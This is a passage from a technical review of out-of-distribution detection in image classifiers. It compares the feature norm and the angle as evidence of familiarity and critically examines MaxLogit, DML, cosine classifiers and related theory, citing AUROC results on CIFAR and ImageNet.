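| Dog | (−0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | − + + + | −3 + 4 + 1 = 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Truck | (−0.3, 0.7, −0.4, 0.6) | − + − + | −3 − 4 + 1 = −6 | 7 | 14 | 24 |

The fourth neuron is on but has a negative weight for cat, so it adds 1 to the norm and subtracts 1 from the hidden logit for cat. If it switched off, both would equal 7. The hidden logit for dog would then be 1, which violates the condition on wrong classes, but the equality for cat would still hold. The equality therefore holds whenever no active neuron has a negative weight for the correct class, which is a weaker condition than the theorem assumes.

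The upper bound is loose for two reasons. It includes neurons that are off but have a positive sign, and it treats every mismatch as if it involved the largest activation in the layer.

All of this concerns the L1 norm, whereas the length r that multiplies the cosines in the logits is Euclidean. Park and colleagues extend the result to other norms with Hölder's inequality, which for a layer of d neurons gives

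r ≤ ‖h‖₁ ≤ √d · r

Park and colleagues infer that if one norm is large or small, so is the other. But the ratio between the norms can vary by a factor of up to √d, which is 22.6 for a layer of 512 neurons and 45.3 for one of 2,048, so the two norms can rank images differently. For example, a vector with a single activation of 10 has an L1 norm and a Euclidean norm of 10, while a vector with 100 activations of 0.5 has a larger L1 norm of 50 but a smaller Euclidean norm of 5. They acknowledge that detection performance varies with the choice of norm. The theorem therefore gives only loose support to detectors that depend on r.

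### The norm as summed evidence

With ReLU features, the hidden logit of a class is the activation that counts for the class minus the activation that counts against it. The L1 norm is the sum of these two amounts. It measures evidence for a class only if almost nothing counts against that class. Otherwise it measures total activation, including activation that supports different classes.

In the four-neuron example, an unfamiliar image might produce h = (4, 4, 0, 0). Its L1 norm is 8, the same as for the cat. But each class has a positive sign for one of the two active neurons and a negative sign for the other, so all three hidden logits are 0. The norm equals the highest hidden logit that any pattern of signs could give, whether or not a real class has that pattern.

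Even if the equality holds, "confidence" here means the value of the largest hidden logit, not its lead over the others. For h = (0, 7, 0, 0), the hidden logits of dog and truck both equal the norm of 7, so the confidence is 7 even though the hidden classifier favors neither class over the other.

Some evidence suggests that the norm follows how much of an object is recognisable. *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (2022) compares the car photographs with the shortest and longest vectors in a training set. In many of the short-vector images, random cropping had removed characteristic parts of the car, or other objects covered it or competed with it. In the long-vector images, the lighting and camera angle made the distinctive parts easy to see. The difference also appeared within single classes, so it was not only due to some cars having more distinctive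 designs. But the comparison is qualitative, and all the images show familiar kinds of object.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, apply a similar idea to unfamiliar objects. They propose that MaxLogit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on animals may have neurons that activate for fur or ears, but nothing in its training would lead it to develop any for the parts of a bicycle. A bicycle would then activate few neurons strongly, so its feature norm and logits would both be small. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about ten activations above 1 on average, while images of the other four classes had six.

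To check that the missing activity came from the object and not from the background, they trained a network on eight object classes and blurred the object in each test photograph. If blurring lowers a neuron's activation, the neuron detects something that is present in the object. If blurring raises it, the neuron detects an absence. They then compared the contributions to the top logit in unfamiliar images with the average contributions in familiar ones. For the unfamiliar image with the lowest MaxLogit, the shortfall was made up as follows:

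| Type of neuron | Weight for the class | Shortfall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a presence | Positive | 6.23 |
| Detects an absence | Negative | 1.11 |
| Detects a presence | Negative | 0.13 |
| Detects an absence | Positive | 0.05 |

The first row accounts for 83% of the total. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, these neurons produced nearly all the variation in the score. The unfamiliar images that scored as most familiar activated these neurons more strongly than the average familiar image did, so an unfamiliar object can have familiar features.

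As the second row shows, a neuron that switches on because a familiar part is missing lowers the logit of the class but raises the norm. To address this weakness, Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm also accounts for how many neurons are off.

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from their hypothesis. One was that MaxLogit would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures the distance from a feature vector to the nearest class mean and does not select the neurons relevant to each class. In five tests, MaxLogit's AUROCs ranged from 73.2% to 88.3%, and the Mahalanobis method's from 45.4% to 63.5%. But this ranking depends on the network. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, which used a network trained with cosine logits, the Mahalanobis method reached 92.2% and MaxLogit 86.8%.

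Another prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make its image look unfamiliar. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to chance. This supports the hypothesis more directly because blurring removes familiar features without introducing an unknown object.

The third prediction was that training on additional classes would give the network more useful features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 others to the training set raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score ignored the logits of the added classes. This gain could have another explanation, because any training that improves the classifier may also improve detection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

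If the hypothesis is right, a photograph of a novel object next to a familiar one should be judged familiar, because the familiar object activates all the usual neurons. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) computes logits for each detected object and cites their work for the premise that unfamiliar objects produce small logits.

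### The assumption about unfamiliar inputs

The theorem alone does not imply that unfamiliar images have smaller norms. Park and colleagues add a corollary for that purpose. Let δ be the upper bound on the gap for an unfamiliar image. If the image's largest hidden logit plus δ is still below the largest hidden logit of every ID image, then

‖h_OOD‖₁ ≤ v_OOD + δ < v_ID ≤ ‖h_ID‖₁

The proof is correct, but the corollary assumes most of what needs explaining. It attributes the small norms of unfamiliar images to low hidden confidence without explaining why that confidence is low. Park and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that guarantees low confidence on OOD inputs under certain regularity conditions. Such a guarantee can't cover every input, because Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence generally approaches 1 far from the training data.

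The assumption is also hard to satisfy. For the unfamiliar image with h = (4, 4, 0, 0), δ is at least 16. Every familiar image would therefore need a hidden logit above 16, but the cat's is 6. The conclusion also fails for some real networks, so *Mahalanobis++* suggests that norm-based detectors may need special training.

According to the familiarity hypothesis, the low confidence arises because unfamiliar objects lack the features the network has learned. Kang and colleagues give a more geometric explanation. They found that the weight matrices of trained networks act mainly on a small set of directions, and that the activations of training images lie largely along them. For distorted inputs, a smaller share of the activation lay along these directions, especially in later layers. Multiplying by the next weight matrix therefore preserved less of the signal, and the loss accumulated from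 layer to layer.

They also prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks without biases that separate two classes. As such networks get deeper and wider, each weight matrix approaches rank one, meaning that it responds to a single direction. If the activations of OOD inputs have almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. This theorem also has a premise about OOD inputs, but it is less circular than the corollary because the premise concerns the direction of activations rather than confidence. Kang and colleagues' measurements support the premise for rotated and noisy images, but they don't establish whether it holds for photographs of unknown objects.

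### Does training lengthen the vectors of familiar images?

Vaze and colleagues give a different explanation in an appendix, based on what cross-entropy rewards. If an image's feature vector has length r and a fixed direction, its loss changes with r at the rate

dL/dr = Σ_k p_k a_k − a_y

where a_k is the logit of class k per unit of length, as before, and y is the correct class. If the network classifies the image correctly, a_y is the largest of the a_k and the weighted average cannot exceed it. A longer vector then lowers the loss. If the network prefers a wrong class, the average eventually exceeds a_y as r grows, and a longer vector raises the loss.

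In the earlier ten-class example, a vector of length 5 that points at the correct class has a loss of 0.03, compared with 2.30 for a vector of length zero. If it points at a wrong class, the loss is 5.59, and shrinking the vector to zero would lower the loss to 2.30. Training therefore tends to lengthen the vectors of images the network classifies correctly and shorten those of images it misclassifies.

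Vaze and colleagues observed the expected pattern in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Known and unknown images had similar norms at the start of training, but the norms of known images then grew much more. Vaze and colleagues suggest that the network produces short feature vectors for unknown images, as it does for difficult training images. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the loss, which is never computed on unknown images.

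Park and colleagues object that the argument is not general. In a network they trained with weight decay, feature norms fell overall during training, yet ID images still had larger norms than OOD images, so the separation does not require norms to grow. This does not refute a relative version of the argument, in which weight decay can shrink all vectors while cross-entropy counteracts the shrinkage more strongly for images that the network recognises. Vaze and colleagues also used weight decay but saw the norms of known images grow, so the overall trend probably depends on the balance between weight decay and cross-entropy.

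A more serious difficulty is that Park and colleagues studied the hidden classifier in networks that compute their logits as cosines divided by a temperature of 0.1. Lengthening the final vector in these networks does not change the loss, so cross-entropy cannot favor longer vectors in the way that Vaze and colleagues describe.

*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows how vectors can grow longer even though the loss doesn't reward length. A cosine depends only on direction, so its gradient with respect to a vector is perpendicular to that vector. A perpendicular step of size t from a vector of length r produces a vector of length √(r² + t²), which is greater than r. Images that resemble many training images in effect get more of these steps, so they should end up with longer vectors.

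Networks that Draganov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without labels fit this account. Feature norms were only slightly smaller on CIFAR-10 test images than on training images, but much smaller on CIFAR-100. Norms also tended to be larger for test images on which the roughly 50 human labellers agreed more, so the norm reflected how clearly an image showed its class as well as whether the network had seen it.

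The proof assumes that each vector can move freely. In a real network, all vectors depend on the same weights, so a training step that helps one image may shorten another's vector. Draganov and colleagues found that vectors sometimes shrank even without weight decay, which they attribute to these shared weights. They leave open whether an image's norm can be bounded in terms of its difference from the training data. A full explanation of norm-based detection would need such a bound.

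### Measuring the hidden classifier

Park and colleagues tested the theorem on a network with five hidden layers of 512 neurons each, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They built a hidden classifier from each layer and followed four quantities:

- the accuracy of the hidden classifier
- the entropy of its predictions, which is low when it puts most of the probability on one class
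- the share of neurons whose sign differs from that of the correct class
- the gap between the L1 norm and the hidden logit of the correct class

Accuracy rose during training and the other three measures fell. Similar trends appeared on MNIST and SVHN, with and without biases, and with two activation functions that let some negative values through. In a ResNet-18, the hidden classifier of the last hidden layer also learned to tell the classes apart.

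The share of mismatched signs and the gap did not always fall together. This can happen because a neuron that is off but has a positive sign for the correct class counts as a mismatch but adds nothing to the gap in the exact formula, while one very active neuron with a negative sign can add a lot.

These measurements show that training moves the norm towards the hidden logit of the correct class. However, they apply only to familiar images, because unfamiliar images have no correct class. The gap between the norm and the hidden logit could remain large for unfamiliar images, and the network has had no training that would close it for them.

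Park and colleagues also tested the largest hidden logit itself as a detection score, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaging the results over five OOD sets.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest hidden logit | 94.22% | 36.89% |
| L1 norm | 92.40% | 43.00% |

The hidden classifier's confidence thus separates familiar from unfamiliar images, as the corollary requires, though far from perfectly. But the two rows differ, so the norm and the largest hidden logit are not equal for every image. The hidden logit equals the norm minus twice the activation that counts against the top class, and this subtraction improved detection. We would expect that if unfamiliar images produce more conflicting activity, like the vector (4, 4, 0, 0). If so, the theorem's equality describes familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, and the gap between the norm and the logit helps tell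 them apart.

The norm can also barely separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the L1 norm of the last hidden layer had an average AUROC of only 57.99% before Park and colleagues corrected it for switched-off neurons.

### Five ways of labelling the same images

The theorem doesn't require the classes to be meaningful, so they could be arbitrary groups of images. Park and colleagues infer that the norm should work as a detector for any network that has learned to tell some set of classes apart. They tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with five labelings and using the L1 norm of the last hidden layer as the detection score.

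| Labeling | Norm separates OOD images from training images | Detection carries over to test images | Activation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten real classes | Yes | Yes | Rises |
| One class per image, without augmentation | Yes | No | Rises |
| One class per image, with augmentation | Yes | Yes | Rises |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No | Rises |
| A single class for all images | No | Nothing to carry over | Stays low |

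Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as cropped or recoloured ones. The third column is based on the difference between two AUROCs, one with training images as the familiar set and the other with new CIFAR-10 images. Park and colleagues group the single-class network with those that had a small difference. But that network had no detection performance to lose, because it did not detect OOD images to begin with.

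Training raised the AUROC on training images in the first four networks, even when the labels were random. Random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so a network can learn them only by memorising individual images. A large norm in that network indicates that the image was in the training set, and a new photograph of a cat gets about the same norm as a photograph of something else. This is useless for a detector, because almost every image of a familiar kind that it receives in practice will be new.

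Of the two networks with one class per image, only the one trained with augmentation had detection that carried over to new images. Without augmentation, each class contains a single picture. With it, each class contains many versions of the same picture, so the network has to find features that survive the changes. Park and colleagues conclude that telling classes apart leads to memorisation, while grouping related images in a class leads to generalisation.

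The results support the claim that the norm does not depend on a particular set of classes. They also limit what "familiar" can mean in the familiarity hypothesis. The features a network detects may be general, such as fur, or specific to one training photograph, and the norm does not distinguish between them. Only the general features help the network recognise new images of known classes.

### Activation entropy

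Park and colleagues link these results to how varied the patterns of active neurons are. If a neuron is on for a share q of the familiar images, its activation entropy is

H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The entropy is zero if the neuron is always on or always off, and reaches its maximum of 0.693 if the neuron is on for half the images. The reasoning is that a hidden classifier with several classes needs different sign patterns for different classes, so each neuron should be on for some images and off for others. With a single class, every image can share one pattern. The activation patterns did collapse in the single-class network and remained varied in the other four.

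In those four networks, the AUROC of the norm rose and fell with the average entropy. Park and colleagues measured both after every epoch, so much of the correlation may come from both increasing during training. They add that entropy grew more in deeper layers, where detection was also better. That comparison has a similar weakness, because deeper layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

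Telling classes apart does not require maximum entropy either. If ten neurons are each on for exactly one of ten equally common classes, they identify the class perfectly, yet each has an entropy of only 0.325.

Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 additional classes also suggests that high activation entropy accompanies the ability to tell classes apart in small experiments but isn't what makes detection work. They called a neuron active if its activation was among the top 40% for the network. With ten training classes, most neurons were active for 30% to 50% of the images. With the additional classes, these shares varied much more, and many neurons became specialised. The definition fixes the average share at 40%, so a wider spread should lower the average entropy, yet detection improved by about 13 points of AUROC. The comparison with Park and colleagues is indirect because Dietterich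 and Guyer used a threshold for "active" above zero and MaxLogit as their score.

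## Experiments that score norm and angle separately

MaxLogit combines the feature norm with the angle between the feature vector and the class weights, so its AUROC alone does not show how much each contributes. Zhang and Xiang therefore tested each as a separate detector. MaxCosine is the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class weight vector. MaxNorm is the feature norm r, which involves no maximum because each image has only one norm. If the weight vectors have equal lengths and there are no biases, MaxLogit ranks images by the product of MaxCosine and MaxNorm.

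### Three losses with an ordinary last layer

The main experiment trained WRN-40-2, a wide residual network with 40 layers, on CIFAR-100 with either plain cross-entropy, focal loss or center loss. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each image by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so training concentrates on hard images. With γ = 2, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001 for an easy image with p = 0.9, but only from 1.20 to 0.59 for a hard one with p = 0.3. Center loss adds to cross-entropy a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and the mean of its class.

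The AUROCs below are averages over SVHN, Textures, Places365, the scene collection iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN.

| Loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | MaxLogit | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.78% | 56.93% | 80.96% | 82.34% |
| Focal loss | 81.52% | 43.85% | 80.18% | 83.14% |
| Center loss | 78.96% | 64.88% | 78.98% | 80.34% |

The last column is a combined score explained below. The norm is the weaker detector here, but including it lowers MaxLogit's score by only 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.3 with focal loss, and not at all with center loss. Zhang and Xiang nonetheless conclude that the norm "encumbers" MaxLogit. MaxLogit performs close to the cosine even when the norm is near chance, which suggests that, in relative terms, the largest cosine varied more from image to image than the norm did.

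### Why a lower average norm may not help

Zhang and Xiang also plotted average feature norms during training on CIFAR-100. The average for OOD images was always below the average for familiar test images. This doesn't ensure that MaxNorm is effective, although they say it "guarantees" it, because AUROC also depends on how much the two sets of norms overlap. If both sets were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 56.93% would correspond to averages only a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

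An AUROC below 50% means that a random OOD image is more likely than not to have a larger norm than a random familiar one. With focal loss, this happened in about 56% of pairs. It can happen even if OOD images have the lower average norm. Suppose three familiar images have norms of 7, 8 and 9, and three OOD images have norms of 2, 9.5 and 10. The averages are 8 and 7.2, but the familiar image has the larger norm in only three of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 33%.

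Averaging over several OOD sets can also hide large differences between them. Zhang and Xiang do not list MaxNorm separately for each set, but they list GradNorm, which is the L1 feature norm multiplied by a measure of how uneven the class probabilities are. For the network trained with cross-entropy, GradNorm averaged 52.84%, close to chance, but it was 90.72% on cropped LSUN, 34.18% on resized LSUN and 32.47% on iSUN. MSP was about 73% on each of the last two sets, so the network was still more confident about familiar images, and GradNorm's below-chance results there probably came from the norm.

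In a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, *GEODE* found that the average feature norm, measured from the overall mean of the features, was 16% lower for near-OOD images than for training images, and 24% lower for far-OOD images. The average largest cosine with a class mean was 0.96 for training images, 0.72 for near-OOD and 0.70 for far-OOD. These gaps in averages are informative only when the spread is also known. They may also overstate how well either measure separates OOD images from new images of the training classes, because a network usually fits its training images more closely than new ones.

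### DML: weighting the two parts

If MaxLogit gives the norm too much influence, a score with an adjustable weight might do better. Zhang and Xiang call theirs Decoupling MaxLogit, or DML:

DML = λ · MaxCosine + MaxNorm

They first divide each part by its sum over ID data, which puts the two on the same scale. They then choose λ according to how well the score detects images of random noise, so the method needs no real OOD images.

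DML with λ = 1 is close to MaxLogit for typical images. Let c and n be the cosine and norm divided by their ID averages. MaxLogit ranks images by log c + log n. When c and n are near 1, their logs are approximately c − 1 and n − 1, so MaxLogit ranks images approximately by c + n. A larger λ gives the angle more influence than it has in MaxLogit.

With all three losses, DML improved on MaxLogit by 1.4 to 3.0 points of AUROC. It also beat the cosine alone by 0.6 to 1.6 points, so the norm helped in every case. The largest of these gains came with focal loss, where the norm by itself was worse than chance. A score that ranks images badly on its own may still help separate images with similar cosines.

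The gains did not carry over to FPR95. On CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, DML accepted 73.98% of OOD images on average, compared with 73.09% for MaxLogit. The increase came almost entirely from cropped LSUN:

| OOD set | AUROC, MaxLogit | AUROC, DML | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped LSUN | 92.86% | 87.57% | 42.50% | 60.28% |
| Average of the other five | 78.57% | 81.29% | 79.22% | 76.73% |

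GradNorm also worked very well on cropped LSUN, so reducing the influence of the norm removed useful evidence. That evidence may partly reflect a flaw in the images. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, noticed that widely shared cropped versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet have a black frame two pixels wide. In their tests with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, removing the frame from the LSUN images lowered the AUROC of MSP from 82.92% to 78.46%. If Zhang and Xiang used the same files, the frame may have affected the norm.

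The advantage also depended on the network. With a ResNet34, GradNorm reached only 56.79% on cropped LSUN, and DML beat MaxLogit there by almost three points. DML raised average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 83.28% to 84.82% with the ResNet34, but only from 82.96% to 83.17% with a DenseNet.

### What changes with a cosine classifier

The next experiment replaced the last layer with a cosine classifier, whose logits are

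z_k = s · cos θ_k

where s is a fixed scale, set to 40. The network can therefore no longer reduce its loss by lengthening feature vectors and has to improve the angles instead.

Replacing the last layer while keeping cross-entropy raised the AUROC from 56.93% to 76.39% for the norm and from 81.78% to 84.14% for the cosine. Zhang and Xiang suggest that an ordinary classifier improves during training by lengthening the feature vectors of easy images, and does little to improve on hard ones. The norms of familiar images would then vary widely, and those of the hard images would be short enough to overlap with the norms of OOD images.

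Vaze and colleagues used the same tendency to explain why the norm works at all. The two accounts are compatible, because lengthening the feature vectors of easy images can raise both the average and the spread of the norms of familiar images. The norm becomes a better or worse detector depending on which effect is larger. Neither account explains why the norm still works with a cosine classifier, though the perpendicular training steps that Draganov and colleagues describe are one possible reason.

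Adding center loss to the cosine classifier raised the AUROC of the norm further, to 89.85%. This loss pulls the feature vectors of a class towards a common point, so their lengths become similar as well as their directions. Once familiar images have nearly the same norm, a modest difference in norm is enough to detect OOD images.

The benefits did not extend to every score. With cross-entropy, the cosine classifier lowered the AUROC of the energy score from 81.08% to 75.55%. Adding center loss then raised it to 89.83%. Classification accuracy fell from 76.56% to 75.36% with the cosine classifier alone but rose to 77.45% with center loss added.

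### Two measures of compactness

Zhang and Xiang relate these results to two properties of the training features. Within-class feature convergence (WFC) measures how far feature vectors scatter around their class mean, relative to the distances between class means. CFC measures the mismatch between the class means and the class weight vectors after scaling. Although both names include the word "convergence", a lower WFC means tighter classes and a lower CFC means closer alignment. The table lists the six networks from the most compact features to the least.

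| Last layer and loss | WFC | MaxNorm | CFC | MaxCosine | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, center loss | 251 | 89.85% | 1.17 | 77.40% | 89.62% |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 396 | 76.39% | 0.62 | 84.14% | 82.53% |
| Cosine, focal loss | 554 | 69.85% | 0.47 | 90.90% | 83.41% |
| Ordinary, center loss | 2,106 | 64.88% | 0.69 | 78.96% | 78.98% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 3,778 | 56.93% | 0.79 | 81.78% | 80.96% |
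| Ordinary, focal loss | 4,115 | 43.85% | 0.75 | 81.52% | 80.18% |

The norm becomes a worse detector at every step down the table, as Zhang and Xiang's account predicts. CFC is less closely linked to the cosine score. The link holds among the cosine classifiers, but among the ordinary ones the network with the lowest CFC has the worst cosine score.

They also plotted each measure against AUROC for eight networks with cosine classifiers, varying the loss and its settings. The plots show a correlation for one architecture and one dataset, but they do not establish that compactness itself improves detection, because changing the loss changes many properties of a network at once. Both measures also use only training images, whereas detection depends on where the features of test and OOD images fall. The proof that cross-entropy reaches its minimum when both measures are zero also concerns only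 training features.

Center loss, which makes features more compact, also lowered MaxCosine with both types of last layer. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports a similar effect in a detector that scales all feature vectors to length 1 and then measures their Mahalanobis distance from each class. On CIFAR-10, adding center loss improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. The difference is small, and the detector had access to some SVHN images before it was tested on others, but the result fits the pattern that center loss makes length more informative and direction less informative.

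### DML+ and the results on ImageNet

Focal loss gives the best cosine score and center loss the best norm score, so Zhang and Xiang trained one cosine classifier with each loss and added the two scores with equal weight. This method, DML+, averaged 91.57% AUROC on CIFAR-100 with WRN-40-2. LogitNorm, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 85.73%.

DML+ uses two networks, and averaging two networks often improves detection by itself. To test whether this explained the gain, Zhang and Xiang averaged the logits of two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Their MaxLogit AUROCs were 89.17% and 89.34% separately and 91.63% together, compared with 97.09% for DML+. Averaging is therefore not the main explanation, but the comparison does not separate the effect of combining norm and angle from that of the better training. On a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine from the focal-loss network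 reached 89.06% alone, and adding the norm lowered this to 87.88%.

The improvements were also uneven on near-OOD images. When CIFAR-10 images were the OOD set for a CIFAR-100 network, DML+ reached an AUROC of 76.69%, slightly below plain MaxLogit's 76.88%. With the datasets swapped, DML+ raised the AUROC from 84.70% to 91.36%.

On ImageNet, the norm performed much better. Zhang and Xiang trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch and obtained these AUROCs:

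| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit, ordinary network | 91.05% | 84.96% | 83.69% | 86.71% | 86.60% |
| DML, ordinary network | 91.61% | 86.14% | 84.68% | 86.72% | 87.28% |
| Cosine, focal-loss network | 93.77% | 89.50% | 86.78% | 94.35% | 91.10% |
| Norm, center-loss network | 97.88% | 94.49% | 91.82% | 85.21% | 92.35% |
| DML+ | 97.50% | 94.01% | 91.42% | 89.70% | 93.16% |

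The norm beat the cosine on three of the four sets and had the higher average, but it fell 9 points behind on Textures. Zhang and Xiang suggest that texture images don't have distinctive norms. A close-up of fabric or stone may activate many of the neurons that respond to familiar surfaces without resembling any one class, which would produce a large norm but a low cosine. This explanation is speculative, but it would also fit the success of ViM, which subtracts activation outside the main directions of the training data and reached 97.52% on Textures.

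### Methods that leave out the norm

Four years before DML, Techapanurak and colleagues dropped the norm from the score. They trained a cosine classifier and used the largest cosine to detect unfamiliar inputs. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, this gave an AUROC of 96.90%, compared with 77.36% for MSP in an ordinary network.

Their classifier differs from Zhang and Xiang's in one important respect. Instead of fixing the scale s, the network predicts it for each image from the feature vector:

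s = exp(BN(w_s · h + b_s))

Here w_s and b_s are learned, and BN is batch normalisation, which standardises values using averages and spreads from training. Since h has not yet been scaled to length 1, a longer feature vector can still increase s and so reduce the loss. The network can therefore adjust its confidence separately through s, which is not used in the detection score.

The separate scale may account for much of the improvement. In tests on resized Tiny ImageNet images, Techapanurak and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time:

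| Network | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with MSP | 89.22% | 76.59% |
| Ordinary logits multiplied by a predicted scale | 95.74% | 88.70% |
| Cosines with a fixed scale of 32 | 96.53% | 89.02% |
| Cosines with a fixed scale of 128 | 62.02% | 94.82% |
| Cosines with a predicted scale | 95.16% | 91.30% |
| The same, without weight decay on the last layer | 97.66% | 95.84% |

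A predicted scale improved the ordinary network almost as much as it improved the cosine classifier. The best fixed scale differed between the datasets, and a poor choice could bring the AUROC close to chance, so a cosine classifier does not guarantee good detection. It also lowered accuracy from 81.04% to 78.53% for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Techapanurak and colleagues do not establish why the method works so well.

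Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, arrived at a similar design from probability theory. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is familiar. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(class | familiar, image) = p(class and familiar | image) / p(familiar | image)

For an unfamiliar image, both quantities on the right may be small. If they are 0.09 and 0.1, the classifier's confidence is 0.9 even though the image is probably unfamiliar. Hsu and colleagues therefore write each logit as a fraction, h_k(x) / g(x), and use either the largest numerator or the denominator as the detection score. In one version, h_k(x) is the cosine with class k, and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the feature vector. The logit then has the same form as the scaled cosine above, with s = 1/g(x).

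Hsu and colleagues argue that training encourages the numerator and denominator to behave like the two probabilities. If an image is typical of its class, the network can easily produce a large numerator. If it isn't, the network can still reduce the loss by shrinking the denominator. However, they acknowledge that nothing in the loss forces the two parts to behave this way, because training includes no unfamiliar images. Results on large datasets have been less impressive. Zhang and Xiang cite earlier work in which Generalized ODIN averaged 82.02% on ImageNet, below the 86.60% that MaxLogit averaged in their own ordinary network.

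Both of these methods change training, so they cannot isolate the effect of removing the norm from the score. Nguyen and colleagues changed only the final calculation in networks that were already trained. They first replaced the logits with cosines between the features and the class weights, then replaced the weights with each class's average feature vector.

| Network and dataset | Original | Cosine with weights | Cosine with class means |
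|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.29% | 92.49% | 92.49% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.39% | 79.77% | 86.95% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.62% | 94.40% | 96.40% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.28% | 75.01% | 89.11% |

Removing the lengths and biases improved the WideResNet's results by one or two points but worsened the DenseNet's by more than five on CIFAR-100. Switching to class means as reference directions brought larger gains in three of the four cases. Much of the success of this method, Class Typical Matching, therefore comes from its choice of reference directions and does not show that the norm was harmful. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison of convolutional networks, the method became more competitive as OOD images grew less similar to the training data, while scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images.

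### A method that keeps the norm

Noh, Jeong and Lee, in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, also trained a cosine classifier but kept the norm as evidence. They start from the same fraction as Hsu and colleagues and compare it with the formula for a cosine:

cos θ_k = (h · w_k / |w_k|) / r

Only the numerator depends on the class, as in the formula for probabilities. They infer that r is proportional to the probability that the image is familiar. This does not follow, because two fractions can be equal even if their numerators and denominators differ, as with 6/3 and 4/2. The analogy suggests a hypothesis about the norm that needs experimental support.

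The experiments partly support it. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the feature norms of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlapped heavily after ordinary training but very little when the network used the cosine classifier. Noh and colleagues also blended pairs of images from the two datasets pixel by pixel. The norm fell steadily as the share of the SVHN image increased, so it changed gradually with unfamiliarity rather than only separating the two datasets. However, blending also makes images look unnatural, which could itself shorten the feature vectors.

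The final score divides the norm by a product of Mahalanobis distances from several layers. The distance for the last hidden layer uses feature vectors scaled to length 1, so their original norm enters the score only through the numerator. The score averaged an AUROC of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 99.2% and 97.4% for the best earlier methods. These results don't show how much the norm contributes, because the distances are strong detectors themselves.

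Noh and colleagues also took networks trained in the ordinary way and retrained only the last block of layers and the classifier with the cosine loss for 20 epochs. These networks detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as networks trained with the cosine loss from the start, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 76.4% to 75.7%. Norm and distance can therefore be combined usefully without training the whole network with the cosine loss.

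### Does the norm hold MaxLogit back?

The claim that the norm hinders MaxLogit holds for only some of Zhang and Xiang's six networks. With a cosine classifier and focal loss, the cosine alone reached 90.90% and MaxLogit 83.41%, so including the norm lowered the result by 7.5 points. (MaxLogit must use the unscaled feature vector here, since otherwise it would rank images as the cosine does.) With center loss, including the norm raised the result by 12.2 points. In ordinary networks on CIFAR-100, including the norm lowers the result slightly.

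A later test suggests that the answer also depends on the dataset, even when the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) subtract the average training feature from the feature vector and measure the angle between the result and the predicted class's weight vector. They multiply the cosine of this angle by the length of the weight vector and add the L1 feature norm, scaled by a small coefficient. They tune the coefficient on random noise, as in DML.

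| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle score | 90.47% | 84.41% |
| Angle score plus L1 norm | 90.46% | 88.56% |

The norm added nothing on CIFAR-10 but improved the average on ImageNet by about four points, although the L1 norm alone reached only 78.91% there. Liu and Qin attribute the difference to looser clusters in the ImageNet network, which make the angle less reliable. On the near-OOD set SSB-hard, adding the Euclidean norm raised the AUROC from 66.81% to 69.12%, whereas adding the L1 norm raised it to 73.90%. Zhang and Xiang tested only the Euclidean norm, so their results may understate how much the norm can contribute.

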